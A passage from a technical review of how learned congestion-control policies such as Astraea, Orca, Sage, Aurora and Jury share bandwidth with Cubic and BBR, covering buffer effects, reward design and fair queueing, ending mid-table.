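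Current learned policies are unlikely to find this solution. *Contracts* points out that policies such as Astraea respond deterministically to averages of past measurements, and argues that such policies cannot create the deliberate variations in delay needed to avoid starvation.

### Policies trained separately

Astraea's copies can agree because Liao and colleagues trained one network for every sender to use. They warned that if each host kept learning on its own, the hosts could end up with different controllers and share bandwidth unpredictably. Policies from different companies carry this risk from the start, because no company's training rewards agreement with another's map.

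A difference in reward alone can make two agents share a link unequally. Suppose a sender takes the current delay d as fixed and chooses the rate x that maximises k · log x − x · d. The best rate is k/d. If two developers use this formula but one sets k to 1,000 and the other to 4,000, their flows will split the link 20 to 80. Copies of either policy would share the link equally, so testing a policy only against itself would not reveal the problem.

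Testing two policies together on a single link could also miss this problem. Suppose one policy sends at 2500/d Mbps and the other at 125,000/d² Mbps, where d is the delay in milliseconds. On a 100 Mbps link, the delay settles at 50 milliseconds and each flow gets 50 Mbps. On a 1,000 Mbps link, it settles at 12.5 milliseconds, and the first flow gets 200 Mbps while the second gets 800. On a 20 Mbps link, the first flow gets more, about 15 Mbps to the second's 5.

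These calculations assume that both flows respond to the same signal and reach a steady state. *Contracts* defines maps only for copies of one controller and does not prove that a common map is necessary or sufficient for fairness. Different maps can sometimes lead to equal shares. For example, Vegas responds to delay and Reno to loss, but the two signals rise together if routers drop more packets as the queue grows, and on some links both maps then give the same rate.

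Developers can measure a policy's map without access to its weights by running copies of it on links of several speeds and plotting rate against delay. If two delay-based policies have different curves, developers can tell from the plots in advance which one is likely to take more of a given link.

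## Sharing a link with Cubic and BBR

A new controller will mostly share links with flows that run Cubic or BBR, rather than with copies of itself. Cubic slows down only after it loses a packet, whereas most learned controllers also respond to delay. The size of the bottleneck buffer determines how much delay builds up before the first loss, so it largely determines which flow slows down first. Several learned controllers take most of the link from Cubic when the buffer is shallow but lose most of it to Cubic when the buffer is deep.

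The reversal follows from how Cubic uses a buffer. A Cubic flow alone on a link fills the buffer, loses a packet and cuts its window by 30%. If the buffer holds 4 BDP, the window peaks at 5 BDP and falls to 3.5, leaving 2.5 BDP in the queue. On a path with a base RTT of 40 milliseconds, the queueing delay then swings between 100 and 160 milliseconds. With a 1 BDP buffer, it swings between 16 and 40 milliseconds. With a 0.2 BDP buffer, the queue empties after every loss and the delay never exceeds 8 milliseconds. A delay-sensitive competitor will therefore slow down almost continuously next to Cubic in the 4 BDP buffer and hardly at all in the 0.2 BDP buffer.

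### Contests with one Cubic flow and with many

Mazilu and colleagues repeated their two-flow tests on a 100 Mbps link with Cubic as the first flow and another controller as the second. The table shows how the two flows split the bandwidth over the last 500 RTTs, for base RTTs of 20 to 200 milliseconds.

| Controller | 0.2 BDP buffer | 1 BDP buffer | 4 BDP buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | takes nearly everything | much less aggressive | friendly, usually unequal |
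| Sage | takes more than Cubic, varies between runs | gives up most of the link | gives up most of the link |
| Astraea | friendly at most RTTs, fairly even | gives way, completely above 140 ms | gives way, completely above 60 ms |
| Vivace | gives way | gives way | gives way |
| BBRv3 | takes most of the link | takes most of the link | friendlier at long RTTs |

In another set of tests, a single flow of each controller started first on a 30-millisecond path, and several Cubic flows joined at random times over the next 500 RTTs. The measure was the single flow's goodput divided by the average goodput of the Cubic flows.

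### Shallow buffers

With a 0.2 BDP buffer, Orca's goodput in the many-flow test was close to 100 times that of the average Cubic flow. Against ten Cubic flows, that ratio would give Orca 91 Mbps and each Cubic flow 0.9 Mbps, compared with 9.1 Mbps each if they shared equally. Orca also dominated a single Cubic flow that had started before it.

A shallow buffer overflows often, and each loss slows Cubic much more than Orca. On short paths Cubic gets about the same rate as Reno, which is roughly 4 Mbps at 1 per cent loss and an RTT of 30 milliseconds. Orca withstood random losses of up to 5 per cent when it was alone on a link, so a loss rate that holds Cubic to a few megabits per second barely slows it. Orca's reward doesn't discourage it from taking more of the link either. Filling a 0.2 BDP buffer lengthens the RTT by only 20 per cent, so a flow that fills the buffer and goes from 50 to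 90 Mbps raises its power (throughput divided by delay) by half.

Astraea took at least ten times the average Cubic flow's goodput. Liao and colleagues had trained it with buffers from 0.1 to 16 BDP, so its training covered this buffer size. But it had competed only with copies of itself, which would all send equally aggressively, whereas Cubic backs off. Astraea's reward also doesn't penalize small queues. It deducts points for latency only when the average exceeds the base delay by more than a set fraction, and a full 0.2 BDP buffer adds little delay. The straight-line approximation of Astraea's map, fitted for a 40-millisecond path, also suggests that small queues don't restrain it. At a queueing delay of 8 milliseconds it gives a rate of 160 Mbps, which is more than the link can carry, so delay alone would never make the flow stop speeding up.

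This tenfold advantage is hard to reconcile with the two-flow tests, in which Astraea was friendly to Cubic at most RTTs with the same buffer size. Mazilu and colleagues treat the two results as consistent, but their descriptions conflict. Different RTTs may explain part of the discrepancy. A full 0.2 BDP buffer adds 6 milliseconds of delay on the 30-millisecond path of the many-flow test, but 20 milliseconds on the 100-millisecond path where they examined the two-flow contest most closely.

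Sage was erratic, with ratios from 1 to 100 in the many-flow test. The recordings it was trained on contained no buffers this small. In the two-flow tests, it usually got more bandwidth than Cubic over the measured period, but when the researchers extended the runs with a 100-millisecond RTT, Sage gradually lost most of its bandwidth. A longer experiment would therefore have given the opposite result at that RTT.

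### A buffer of one BDP

With a 1 BDP buffer, how Orca and Cubic share the link depends on which starts first, because Orca relies on its own records of minimum RTT and maximum bandwidth. On the 100-millisecond path, the two flows converged to an equal split when Orca joined second, but Orca kept almost the whole link when it started first.

Liao and colleagues' own friendliness test, published in 2024, used only this buffer size. One flow of each controller competed with a growing number of Cubic flows on a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 30 milliseconds, the same link settings the Sussex group later used for its many-flow test. Aurora and BBR got 10 to 60 times the average Cubic flow's throughput. Vivace got less than Cubic, and Astraea's ratio was acceptable. Liao and colleagues attribute Astraea's result to its map, because a flow with little bandwidth tolerates more delay than an ordinary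 delay-based controller would and so keeps some bandwidth.

Mazilu and colleagues confirmed the result for Astraea at 1 BDP. It did not hold at the other two buffer sizes, where Astraea either took far too much bandwidth from many Cubic flows or yielded too much to them. The original test was accurate, but its buffer size fell between the two at which Astraea failed to share fairly.

Liao and colleagues explain Aurora's high ratio only by its extremely aggressive behaviour. A more specific cause may be its training, which had random losses and no competitors, and so did not reward Aurora for slowing down after a loss.

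With buffers of 1 and 4 BDP, Sage shared more evenly with several Cubic flows than it did in the shallow buffer, but it became more aggressive as the number of Cubic flows grew. Yen and colleagues had seen the same trend with three and seven Cubic flows. Mazilu and colleagues conjecture that Sage learned to respond to more competition by sending more aggressively, because it trained on competition between only two flows. Nobody has tested this, but it fits an older result. *An experimental study of the learnability of congestion control* (Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, 2014) found that automatically designed protocols could tolerate wrong assumptions about link speed but needed precise ones about the number of senders.

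### Deep buffers

With a 4 BDP buffer, Cubic dominated Astraea regardless of which started first. On a 40-millisecond path, Cubic keeps 100 to 160 milliseconds of delay in such a buffer, far above the roughly 40 milliseconds at which Astraea's map reaches zero. Astraea's reward multiplies excess latency by the sending rate, so the policy learned to shrink its window when the queue is long. This works when all the flows run Astraea, because they all slow down and the queue drains. When Astraea competes with Cubic, the queue stays long and Astraea keeps shrinking its window. Against many Cubic flows, it also lost more bandwidth than it did with the 1 BDP buffer.

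Sage eventually gave up all its bandwidth to a single Cubic flow in the 100-millisecond runs with 1 and 4 BDP buffers, even when it had captured most of the link during start-up. This outcome earns almost no reward under Sage's formula for sharing with Cubic, which gives a flow with no bandwidth a score of e^(−8), or about 0.0003, and a flow with exactly its fair share a score of 1. Mazilu and colleagues attribute the result to the delay-based controllers in Sage's recordings. Sage's second reward, which applies when it has the link to itself, may also contribute. That reward is higher when the queue is short, and Sage has to infer from its own measurements whether a long queue is its own or Cubic's.

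Yen and colleagues reported that Sage shared fairly with Cubic in a two-flow test. The Sussex group reproduced that result with the same settings, but it did not hold on the wider range of paths.

With the deep buffer, Orca got no bandwidth if Cubic started first, because Orca made its estimates on a link that was already full. When Orca started first, the two flows repeatedly approached an equal split and then moved away from it. Mazilu and colleagues think this happened because Orca still adjusts its window with Cubic's rule at every acknowledgement, so the deep buffer gave the Cubic flow time to gain some bandwidth.

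Vivace's weakness does not depend on the buffer size or the starting order. Its utility function penalises a growing queue, whichever flow causes the growth. Suppose a Vivace flow is sending at 50 Mbps while Cubic's growth lengthens the RTT by 10 milliseconds every second. Sending one more megabit per second would then subtract 9 points from Vivace's utility for queue growth and add only 0.6 for throughput. Vivace slows down, and Cubic takes the capacity. With a single Cubic flow, the queue is rarely full and is growing much of the time, so Vivace can often score higher by sending less.

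### The same reversal in BBR

BBR is not trained, but its first version had the same problem. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested BBR's three versions on a research testbed with buffers from 1 to 64 BDP. Against a single Cubic or Reno flow, flows of the first version took more than their fair share in shallow buffers and less in deep ones.

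A model that Ware and colleagues published in 2019 predicted these shares closely. In the model, the original BBR pushes other flows aside until it reaches its limit on data in flight. Leaving out two small corrections, the share of the link that remains for loss-based flows is

p = 1/2 − 1/(2X)

where X is the buffer size in BDP. They get nothing at 1 BDP, a quarter of the link at 2 BDP, three eighths at 4 BDP and almost half in very deep buffers. The model that Mishra and colleagues used to predict a mixed Internet gives BBR less, for example half the link at 3 BDP instead of two thirds.

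The formula does not include the number of loss-based flows. One BBR flow on a 100 Mbps link with a 2 BDP buffer would get 75 Mbps whether it competed with one Cubic flow or ten. Each of the ten would get 2.5 Mbps, a thirtieth of the BBR flow's rate. BBR's share would be even larger with the 1 BDP buffer used in the test by Liao and colleagues. With a very deep buffer, five BBR flows competing with one Cubic flow would together get only half the link, although their fair share would be five sixths.

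These are long-run averages, and the actual shares may never settle. According to *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, the instability arises because Cubic keeps sending while the original BBR pauses about every ten seconds to measure the base RTT. If Cubic's window is large then, its packets remain in the queue and BBR overestimates the base RTT, by about 34 per cent in one measured case. BBR's limit on data in flight rises in proportion, so BBR takes bandwidth from Cubic until the next measurement. By then Cubic's window is small, so the queue drains, BBR's estimate falls and Cubic recovers before the cycle repeats.

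In that model, large buffers, fast links and long paths make the swings more likely. Averaging the new estimate with earlier ones reduces the swings but also makes BBR slower to detect when a path really has become longer.

Google's revisions, BBRv2 and BBRv3, removed the swings but did not produce an even split. In the model's experiments, with a 1.5 BDP buffer, BBRv2 mostly got less than its fair share against Cubic and BBRv3 got more. Sarpkaya and colleagues also found that BBRv2 got too little. Losses in competition with Cubic lower BBRv2's limit on data in flight, which can then stay low. BBRv3 keeps probing after a loss, and it came close to its fair share in their shallow-buffer tests against a single loss-based flow.

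Other studies, including the Sussex one, found that BBRv3 dominated Cubic in shallow buffers. Sarpkaya and colleagues suggest that path length explains such disagreements. They used RTTs of 30 and 40 milliseconds, while a study with the opposite result used 100. A Cubic flow with half of a 100 Mbps link, a 1 BDP buffer and a base RTT of 100 milliseconds takes about 8.5 seconds to regain its window after a loss. On the Sarpkaya group's 50 Mbps link with an RTT of 30 milliseconds, it takes two to four seconds, so BBRv3 has much less time to take over the spare capacity. But path length cannot be the whole explanation, because BBRv3 still got two to three times the average Cubic flow's goodput in the Sussex group's many-flow test at 30 milliseconds.

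In deep buffers, BBRv3 was friendlier to a single Cubic flow than it had been in smaller buffers, but it took even more bandwidth from many Cubic flows. Mazilu and colleagues attribute both results to Cubic filling the buffer and distorting BBRv3's estimates of RTT and bandwidth. This could explain both, because an inflated RTT estimate raises BBRv3's limit on data in flight, while a bandwidth estimate made on a crowded link lowers it. Their measurements do not show which error was larger in each test.

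### Whether a policy could learn to cause losses

So far the aggressive controllers have harmed Cubic by disregarding losses. In *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) warned that an agent that competed selfishly with TCP during training might also occasionally cause packet loss just to make TCP back off. Their own agent, an early version of Aurora called Custard, had never trained with another sender.

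Aurora's published reward suggests that an Aurora flow could gain by causing losses that make Cubic slow down. Suppose an Aurora flow and a Cubic flow each have 250 packets per second on a link that carries 500, and the buffer is nearly full. Aurora speeds up until the buffer overflows, and both flows lose 10 per cent of their packets for one monitor interval. The losses reduce Aurora's reward by 200 points. Cubic cuts its rate to about 175 packets per second, and if Aurora uses the freed 75, its reward rises by 750 points in each interval until Cubic starts to recover. A policy can learn to do this only if its training includes Cubic and gives enough weight to later rewards. In 2018, Jay and colleagues mostly used a discount factor of 0, which ignores later rewards. The 2019 version of Aurora counted them but still trained alone.

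The contests with Cubic cannot confirm or rule out the warning, because none of the policies in them learned by competing selfishly with a live Cubic flow. Astraea trained among its own copies. Sage learned from recordings of contests with Cubic, but its reward falls if it takes more than its fair share, so it had no incentive to take Cubic's. Orca's results seem to fit the warning better, since its flows retransmitted many packets in a shallow buffer and Cubic yielded almost all of its bandwidth to it. But the test that recorded the retransmissions contained only Orca flows, and a controller that sends too fast would produce the same pattern.

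The original BBR shows that heavy losses can crowd out other flows even when no sender has learned to use them for that purpose. Sarpkaya and colleagues confirmed that it causes high loss in shallow buffers, where it also takes the most bandwidth from Cubic and Reno.

There is also indirect evidence that reinforcement learning can find and exploit the conditions under which a controller backs off. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to make a controller perform as badly as possible by varying the link's bandwidth, within limits on how abruptly it could change. The adversary lowered Cubic's use of the available bandwidth by 19 per cent and Orca's by 12 per cent. The largest drop, 30 per cent, was for TCP LP, which is designed to yield to other traffic at early signs of congestion. The adversary repeatedly triggered that response, which kept TCP LP from using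 available bandwidth.

This adversary had an easier task than a selfish sender would. It controlled the link and was rewarded directly for the damage, whereas a sender can only add its own packets and loses some of them when the buffer overflows. Researchers could test directly whether a sender learns to cause losses by training a policy against live Cubic flows, rewarding it for its own throughput, and then examining when losses occur. A policy that ignores loss would keep its rate high throughout, while one that had learned to cause losses would speed up briefly when the buffer was nearly full and then take the capacity that Cubic gave up.

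## Training controllers to share

A sender on the Internet cannot measure how evenly a link is shared, so Liao and colleagues trained Astraea on emulated links, where they could record every flow and reward even sharing. They used the recordings only to adjust the policy during training. Once trained, the policy needs only the sender's measurements of its own flow.

### Several flows, one policy

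Each training run puts two to five flows on a link with a capacity of 40 to 160 Mbps and a base RTT of 10 to 140 milliseconds. Some flows have longer RTTs than others. Flows start at random times and last for random periods, so the policy cannot depend on one pattern of arrivals. Every flow runs a copy of the same neural network, called the actor, which adjusts the flow's congestion window every 30 milliseconds.

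The actor takes in eight statistics about its own flow for each of the last five intervals, or 40 numbers in total. Six of the statistics are ratios, such as current throughput divided by the highest throughput so far. The other two are absolute values, namely the flow's highest throughput and lowest latency so far. The actor outputs one number between −1 and 1, which changes the window by at most 2.5 per cent per interval, using the same rule that Aurora applies to its rate.

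A second network, the critic, runs only during training. It predicts how much reward will follow a flow's action, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher predicted reward. The critic's inputs are the flow's own statistics and twelve numbers about the whole link, including capacity, buffer size, the number of flows, and the highest and lowest throughput among them.

The critic needs these numbers because a flow's reward depends on what the other flows do. Suppose one flow slightly increases its window just as a third flow joins. The reward drops because the new flow has almost no bandwidth yet. If the critic had only the first flow's measurements, it would tend to attribute the drop to the larger window, and training would discourage an action that had little to do with it. Since the critic also receives the number of flows, it can learn to predict the drop. After training,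 Liao and colleagues discard the critic and install only the actor on each sender.

### What the reward counts

All the flows on a link receive the same reward:

R = 0.1 · R_thr − 0.02 · R_lat − R_loss − 0.02 · R_fair − 0.01 · R_stab

R_thr is the flows' combined throughput divided by the link's capacity. R_lat measures excess latency, and R_loss is the average loss relative to throughput. R_stab measures how much each flow's throughput has fluctuated over the last five intervals, and R_fair measures how much throughput differs between flows.

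Aurora's reward increases for a flow that takes bandwidth from another. Astraea's throughput term, R_thr, does not change, because it counts combined throughput. If the two flows had equal throughput before the transfer, Astraea's fairness term lowers the reward for both.

The printed fairness term is

R_fair = √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n · (Σx_i)²) )

where x_i is flow i's average throughput over the last five intervals, x̄ is the mean of those averages and n is the number of flows. For two flows at 60 and 40 Mbps, each is 10 Mbps from the mean, so the numerator is 200. The denominator is 2 × 100², or 20,000, and the square root of 200 / 20,000 is 0.10.

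The paper's text gives 0.19 for the same split. Dividing by the mean throughput instead of the total would give 0.20, and the stability term does divide by a mean, so the text's figure may come from a version of the fairness term that did the same. The gap between the two versions grows with the number of flows. If the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs is 20 per cent of their mean, the printed term is 0.10 for two flows and 0.04 for five, while the alternative is 0.20 in both cases. If Liao and colleagues trained with the printed version, the penalty for unequal sharing was weakest on the links with the most flows.

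They chose this term over Jain's index because the index hardly changes near equality. It falls by only 0.038 when an even split between two flows becomes 60/40, and by 0.0004 at 51/49, where the printed fairness term has already reached 0.01. The fairness term still gives training a usable signal when the flows are almost equal because it depends on the gap between them, while the index depends on the square of that gap.

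The weight on fairness is small, at 0.02. A 60/40 split incurs a penalty of 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, the same as leaving 2 per cent of the link idle. If one of two flows had the whole link, the penalty would equal that for leaving 10 per cent idle. A small weight may be enough, because the penalty does not have to outweigh any gain from taking another flow's bandwidth. Liao and colleagues found that the average Jain's index barely changed when they varied the weight between 0.05 and 0.35, although the 0.02 they list for the final policy is below that range.

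The policy maximises the discounted sum of future rewards. Every interval of unequal sharing lowers that sum, so reaching equal shares sooner gives a higher total, even though the reward has no term for convergence speed.

### How evenly Astraea flows share

In their main test, Liao and colleagues started three Astraea flows 40 seconds apart on a 100 Mbps link with an RTT of 30 milliseconds and a 1 BDP buffer. Over ten repetitions, Jain's index averaged 0.991 while at least two flows were active. For two flows, that means a split of about 55 to 45. After a flow arrived or left, throughput took an average of 0.408 seconds to come within 10 per cent of the fair share, compared with 1.5 seconds for Orca and 3.4 for Vivace. Once a new flow had converged, its throughput was also steadier, with a standard deviation of 2.1 Mbps, less than half that of Orca or Vivace.

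Liao and colleagues also tested two to eight flows on links of 20 to 200 Mbps with RTTs of 30 to 200 milliseconds, well beyond the training range. The average index stayed above 0.95 everywhere, though it was lower at RTTs of 150 and 200 milliseconds. It also dipped on slow, short paths, which they attribute to rounding. A 20 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT holds only 50 packets. If eight flows share it, each has a window of about six packets, so a change of 2.5 per cent is a fraction of a packet.

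Mazilu and colleagues at Sussex found much of the same in their retest with two flows. Astraea shared very evenly at base RTTs within its training range, whatever the buffer size. At 80 milliseconds, where an equal share of the path is about 333 packets, the two windows differed by only about 50 packets. When the flows had different RTTs, Astraea was the fairest controller in the study, even if one RTT was longer than any in training. But sharing was less even when both RTTs were above 140 milliseconds, or when the link was slower than those in training.

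In the Sussex test, on a path with three bottlenecks, Astraea was the only learned controller that stayed close to the proportional split with every buffer size, as long as the RTT was within Astraea's training range. Liao and colleagues had found nearly max-min shares in their own two-link test, but each flow in that test had only one bottleneck at a time. In the Sussex test, all three links were full, so the long flow measured the delay of three queues and slowed down more.

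The two groups disagree most about larger numbers of flows. When Mazilu and colleagues started four Astraea flows 25 seconds apart on a path with a 20-millisecond RTT, the flows settled quickly, but not all of them got a fair share. Both the number of flows and the RTT were within the training range. At 200 milliseconds, the flows again settled quickly but shared the bandwidth very unequally, with the first flow taking bandwidth from all the later ones. This result is hard to reconcile with an average index above 0.95 at the same RTT.

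Mazilu and colleagues found a possible reason in the configuration files that came with Astraea's code. The files set the emulated links to fair queueing, in which the router divides capacity among the flows. Such a router can produce nearly equal shares even when the senders would not, so the original figures of 0.991 and 0.408 seconds may be partly due to the router. The files do not prove that the published runs used this setting. But two Astraea flows also shared the Sussex links evenly, without fair queueing, so the policy must have learned a good deal about sharing.

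The first flow's advantage may also come from the actor's two absolute inputs. A flow that joins a busy link can record these inputs wrongly, as Orca flows can. Nobody has tested whether correcting them would restore equal sharing.

### Changing one part of Aurora

Joint training requires a new environment, a critic and a new reward. Mbrice and Liu, in their course project, asked whether a smaller change to Aurora would be enough. They kept its network structure, its rate rule and its range of training links, and made one change at a time:

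- They subtracted a penalty from the reward when a flow appeared to exceed its fair share.
- They added two inputs, an estimate of the number of competing flows and the flow's own throughput as a fraction of estimated capacity.
- They raised the reward's penalty for packet loss from 2,000 to 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000.

Each modified policy then shared a simulated link with one plain Aurora flow, which joined 50 monitor intervals later. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

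| Change to Aurora | Jain's index | Modified flow (Mbps) | Plain Aurora flow (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (two plain flows) | 0.901 | – | – |
| fair-share penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| fair-share penalty, weight 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| fair-share penalty, weight 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| fair-share penalty, weight 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| two extra inputs | 0.863 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
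| loss penalty 4,000 | 0.820 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| loss penalty 8,000 | 0.873 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| loss penalty 16,000 | 0.832 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

No modified version was as fair as two plain Aurora flows, which scored 0.901. Mbrice and Liu conclude that modest reward shaping achieves the best fairness, but this is true only among the modified versions. Results vary so much between runs that the best version of each change is within two standard errors of the plain pair. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the modified versions share better than plain Aurora, though it does not show that they share worse.

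The fair-share penalty may have failed because of how it estimates a fair share. With weight λ, the reward becomes

r′ = r − λ · max(0, x − Ĉ/N)

where x is the flow's throughput, N is the number of flows and Ĉ is an estimate of the link's capacity. Mbrice and Liu estimate the capacity by multiplying the flow's sending rate by its send ratio. When no packets are lost, the send ratio is 1 and the result is simply the flow's own throughput. With two flows, the estimated fair share is then always half of what the flow is getting. A flow with a tenth of the link pays the penalty just as a flow with nine tenths does, in proportion to its rate. Unless their code uses a different estimate, the penalty merely reduces the weight on throughput. If it is in the same units as the rest of the reward, a λ of 2 lowers that weight from 10 to 9.

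The strongest penalty produced the most aggressive flow in the table, even though a lower weight on throughput should make a policy gentler. Mbrice and Liu suggest that this policy learned to speed up while it was alone on the link and then kept its lead. They did not vary the length of the head start, which would have tested the idea. They also trained each version from only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from different seeds, so one unlucky training run could also explain the drop to 0.638.

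The loss penalty had a clearer effect. At a penalty of 4,000, the modified flow took more than twice as much as plain Aurora, and at 8,000 and 16,000 it took much less. Mbrice and Liu attribute the lower index at 16,000 to the same cause as the failure of the strongest fair-share penalty, but the shares show the opposite problem, with the modified flow giving up too much. Some value between 4,000 and 8,000 might have produced an equal split, but it would be specific to this opponent because it would balance the modified policy against plain Aurora's level of aggression.

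All of these tests paired a modified policy with a plain one, so they show what would happen if a single operator changed its controller. They did not measure how evenly copies of a modified policy would share with each other.

### The modified versions against Cubic

Mbrice and Liu also replaced the plain Aurora flow with a Cubic flow and used the best version of each change.

| Policy competing with Cubic | Policy's throughput (Mbps) | Cubic's throughput (Mbps) | Ratio | Harm to Cubic |
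|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain Aurora | 3.03 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 0.24 |
| fair-share penalty, weight 2 | 3.24 | 0.25 | 13.0 | 0.33 |
| two extra inputs | 3.17 | 0.28 | 11.4 | 0.28 |
| loss penalty 8,000 | 2.35 | 0.45 | 5.2 | 0.12 |

Only the higher loss penalty reduced the ratio, from 9.5 to 5.2. The fair-share penalty, which had the highest index against plain Aurora, had the worst ratio against Cubic. Mbrice and Liu had expected the opposite ranking. They thought Cubic would exploit a policy that backed off after losses, and that an explicit fair-share threshold would be harder to exploit.

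The harm figures are surprisingly low for such unequal splits. Plain Aurora got 9.5 times Cubic's throughput, yet Cubic lost on average only 24 per cent of the throughput it achieved alone. In many runs Cubic must have been slow even without a competitor, probably because the simulator drops up to 5 per cent of packets at random. Much of the ratio therefore comes from Cubic's weakness under random loss rather than from bandwidth Aurora took. Raising the loss penalty halved the average harm, but the difference is only about twice its standard error, and it too rests on one training run.

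Better evidence that Aurora's aggression depends on its training comes from *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* (Tian, Liao and colleagues, 2025). As a comparison for their own design, they retrained Aurora and other learned controllers with 2 to 10 concurrent flows, some of them running Cubic. On a 100 Mbps link with a 1 BDP buffer, the retrained Aurora got less bandwidth than a competing Cubic flow. The original Aurora had taken 10 to 60 times the average Cubic flow's throughput on a similar link. The new training also had much less random loss, at most 0.1 per cent instead of 5, so the competing flows may not explain the whole change.

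### Taking bandwidth out of the policy's inputs

Tian and colleagues designed the controller Jury to address Astraea's failures outside its training range. They had trained a version of Astraea on links of up to 100 Mbps, and three of its flows shared a 100 Mbps link almost perfectly but a 350 Mbps link badly. They blamed the inputs that describe bandwidth. On a faster link, the highest recorded throughput takes values that never appeared in training, and the neural network responds to them unpredictably.

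Removing the throughput inputs from Astraea and retraining it did not solve the problem, as the flows hardly converged even on the training links. Two flows at the same bottleneck measure the same delay and the same losses. Without throughput inputs, the controller therefore gives a flow at 80 Mbps and a flow at 20 Mbps the same action, and the gap between them never closes.

Jury divides the work between a neural network and a hand-written formula. The network's only inputs are the change in RTT from one interval to the next and the change in the fraction of packets delivered. These inputs are comparable across links of different speeds. If the flows together send 5 per cent more than a link can carry, the RTT rises by 1.5 milliseconds over a 30-millisecond interval, whether the link's capacity is 20 or 2,000 Mbps. The network outputs a range of actions, with mean μ and radius δ, rather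 than a single action, and in principle every flow at the bottleneck gets the same range.

The formula then places each flow within the range according to how much of the link it occupies. A flow can estimate this from its own traffic, because on a full link a large flow gains less than a small one by speeding up. Suppose two flows fill a 100 Mbps link at 80 and 20 Mbps. If the larger one raises its sending rate by 10 per cent, it sends 88 of the 108 Mbps that now arrive at the link, and its throughput rises to 81.5 Mbps, a gain of 1.9 per cent. If instead the smaller one raises its rate by 10 per cent, its throughput rises to 21.6 Mbps, a gain of 7.8 per cent. In general, if a flow multiplies its rate by a and its throughput changes by a factor of g, its share of the link is

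s = (a − g) / (g · (a − 1))

For the larger flow, this is (1.1 − 1.0185) / (1.0185 × 0.1), or 0.8, and for the smaller one it is 0.2. The flow's action is then

action = μ + (1 − 2s) · δ

If the network outputs a mean of 0 and a radius of 0.5, the larger flow's action is −0.3 and the smaller flow's is +0.3. The larger flow then shrinks its window while the smaller flow enlarges its own, which narrows the gap between them. Training cannot undo this step because the designers wrote it by hand.

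The estimate assumes that the other flows hold their rates steady. If two flows sharing a link both raise their rates by 10 per cent at once, neither gains throughput, and each calculates that it has the whole link. The estimate is also sensitive to noise, because Jury changes its window by at most 2.5 per cent per interval. After a change of that size, an error of 1 per cent in measured throughput shifts the estimated share by about 0.4. Jury therefore averages its estimates over time and limits extreme measurements to a preset range. When its action is close to zero, it often makes the largest possible increase or decrease instead, chosen at random, so that there is a response to measure.

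The formula also has less effect on crowded links. Flows with 80 and 20 per cent of a link get actions that differ by 1.2δ. Flows with 4 and 2 per cent get actions that differ by only 0.04δ, so with the same δ their ratio changes about thirty times more slowly, even though one has twice the share of the other. Tian and colleagues tested 20 flows, half with an RTT of 30 milliseconds and half with 90. The two groups averaged 10.3 and 11.1 Mbps per flow, but these averages don't show differences within each group.

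In 60 tests with three flows, Jury had an average Jain's index of 0.94, the highest of the eight controllers compared but only slightly above Orca's 0.91. The links ranged from 20 to 400 Mbps, although Jury had trained only on links of 20 to 100 Mbps. Jury's 5th percentile was 0.82, which is equivalent to one flow having about 55 per cent of the link and the other two about 22 per cent each. Five Jury flows with RTTs from 70 to 210 milliseconds shared a link almost equally.

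These results come only from Jury's designers. They say the source code is public, but Mazilu and colleagues list it as unavailable and could not include Jury in their retest. An independent test would be particularly useful because the designers' results for Astraea held up only in part.

### The assumption of a common policy

Jury's formula equalises shares only if the flows' networks produce the same range. If two companies train Jury separately, one network's mean might be 0.2 higher than the other's under the same delay and loss, with a radius of 0.5 for both. The two actions would then be equal when the flows' shares are 60 and 40 per cent, and the split would stay there. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee convergence only among flows that use the same controller.

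Astraea depends on a common policy even more directly. All flows share one set of weights during training, so each update changes every flow at once. The actor trains only alongside copies of its current version, so it learns to share with senders that respond to congestion exactly as it does. The fairness term rewards this mutual adjustment, but training does not prepare the policy for senders that respond differently.

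Learning after deployment would create such differences. A host that kept training Astraea on its own connections would lack the information about other flows that the critic and the reward require, so it would have to optimise something it could measure locally. Pappone and colleagues report that Mutant, which switches among existing controllers as it learns, did negligible harm to competing flows, which suggests that learning on a live connection need not be harmful. But Mutant can only choose from a fixed set of controllers, which limits how far the behaviour of two hosts can diverge. That limit would not apply to two neural networks that kept changing their weights.

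This is why Liao and colleagues warn against separate online learning. They suggest that a network administrator collect data, retrain the policy centrally and send the same update to every host. A company could do this inside its own data centres, but no administrator controls all the senders that meet at a bottleneck on the public Internet. Each operator there decides which policy to install and when to replace it.

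## What the network can enforce

In almost all the contests so far, every packet at the bottleneck waited in one queue, and a flow that put more packets into the queue got more of the link. A router can instead divide the link among the flows itself, and then a flow's share depends much less on which controller it runs or who trained it.

### Fair queueing

A router that uses fair queueing keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn, sending about the same amount of data from each. It skips empty queues, so other flows can use whatever capacity one flow leaves. Suppose three flows want to send 10, 50 and 80 Mbps over a 100 Mbps link:

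1. An equal division would give each flow 33.3 Mbps. The first flow wants only 10, so its packets hardly wait and it gets all 10.
2. That leaves 90 Mbps for the other two flows, or 45 each.
3. Both want more than 45, so neither leaves any capacity for the other. Their queues fill, and the router drops the excess, which is 5 Mbps of the second flow's traffic and 35 Mbps of the third's.

The result is the max-min fair allocation of 10, 45 and 45. In *Congestion Control With Explicit Rate Indication*, Charny, Clark and Jain extend the calculation to a whole network. They treat a flow with limited demand as if it crossed an extra link whose capacity equals that demand.

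The table shows what happens if the third flow changes its rate while the others keep sending 10 and 50 Mbps. The single-queue results assume that every packet is equally likely to be lost.

| Third flow sends (Mbps) | Shares with a single queue (Mbps) | Shares with fair queueing (Mbps) | Third flow's loss with fair queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
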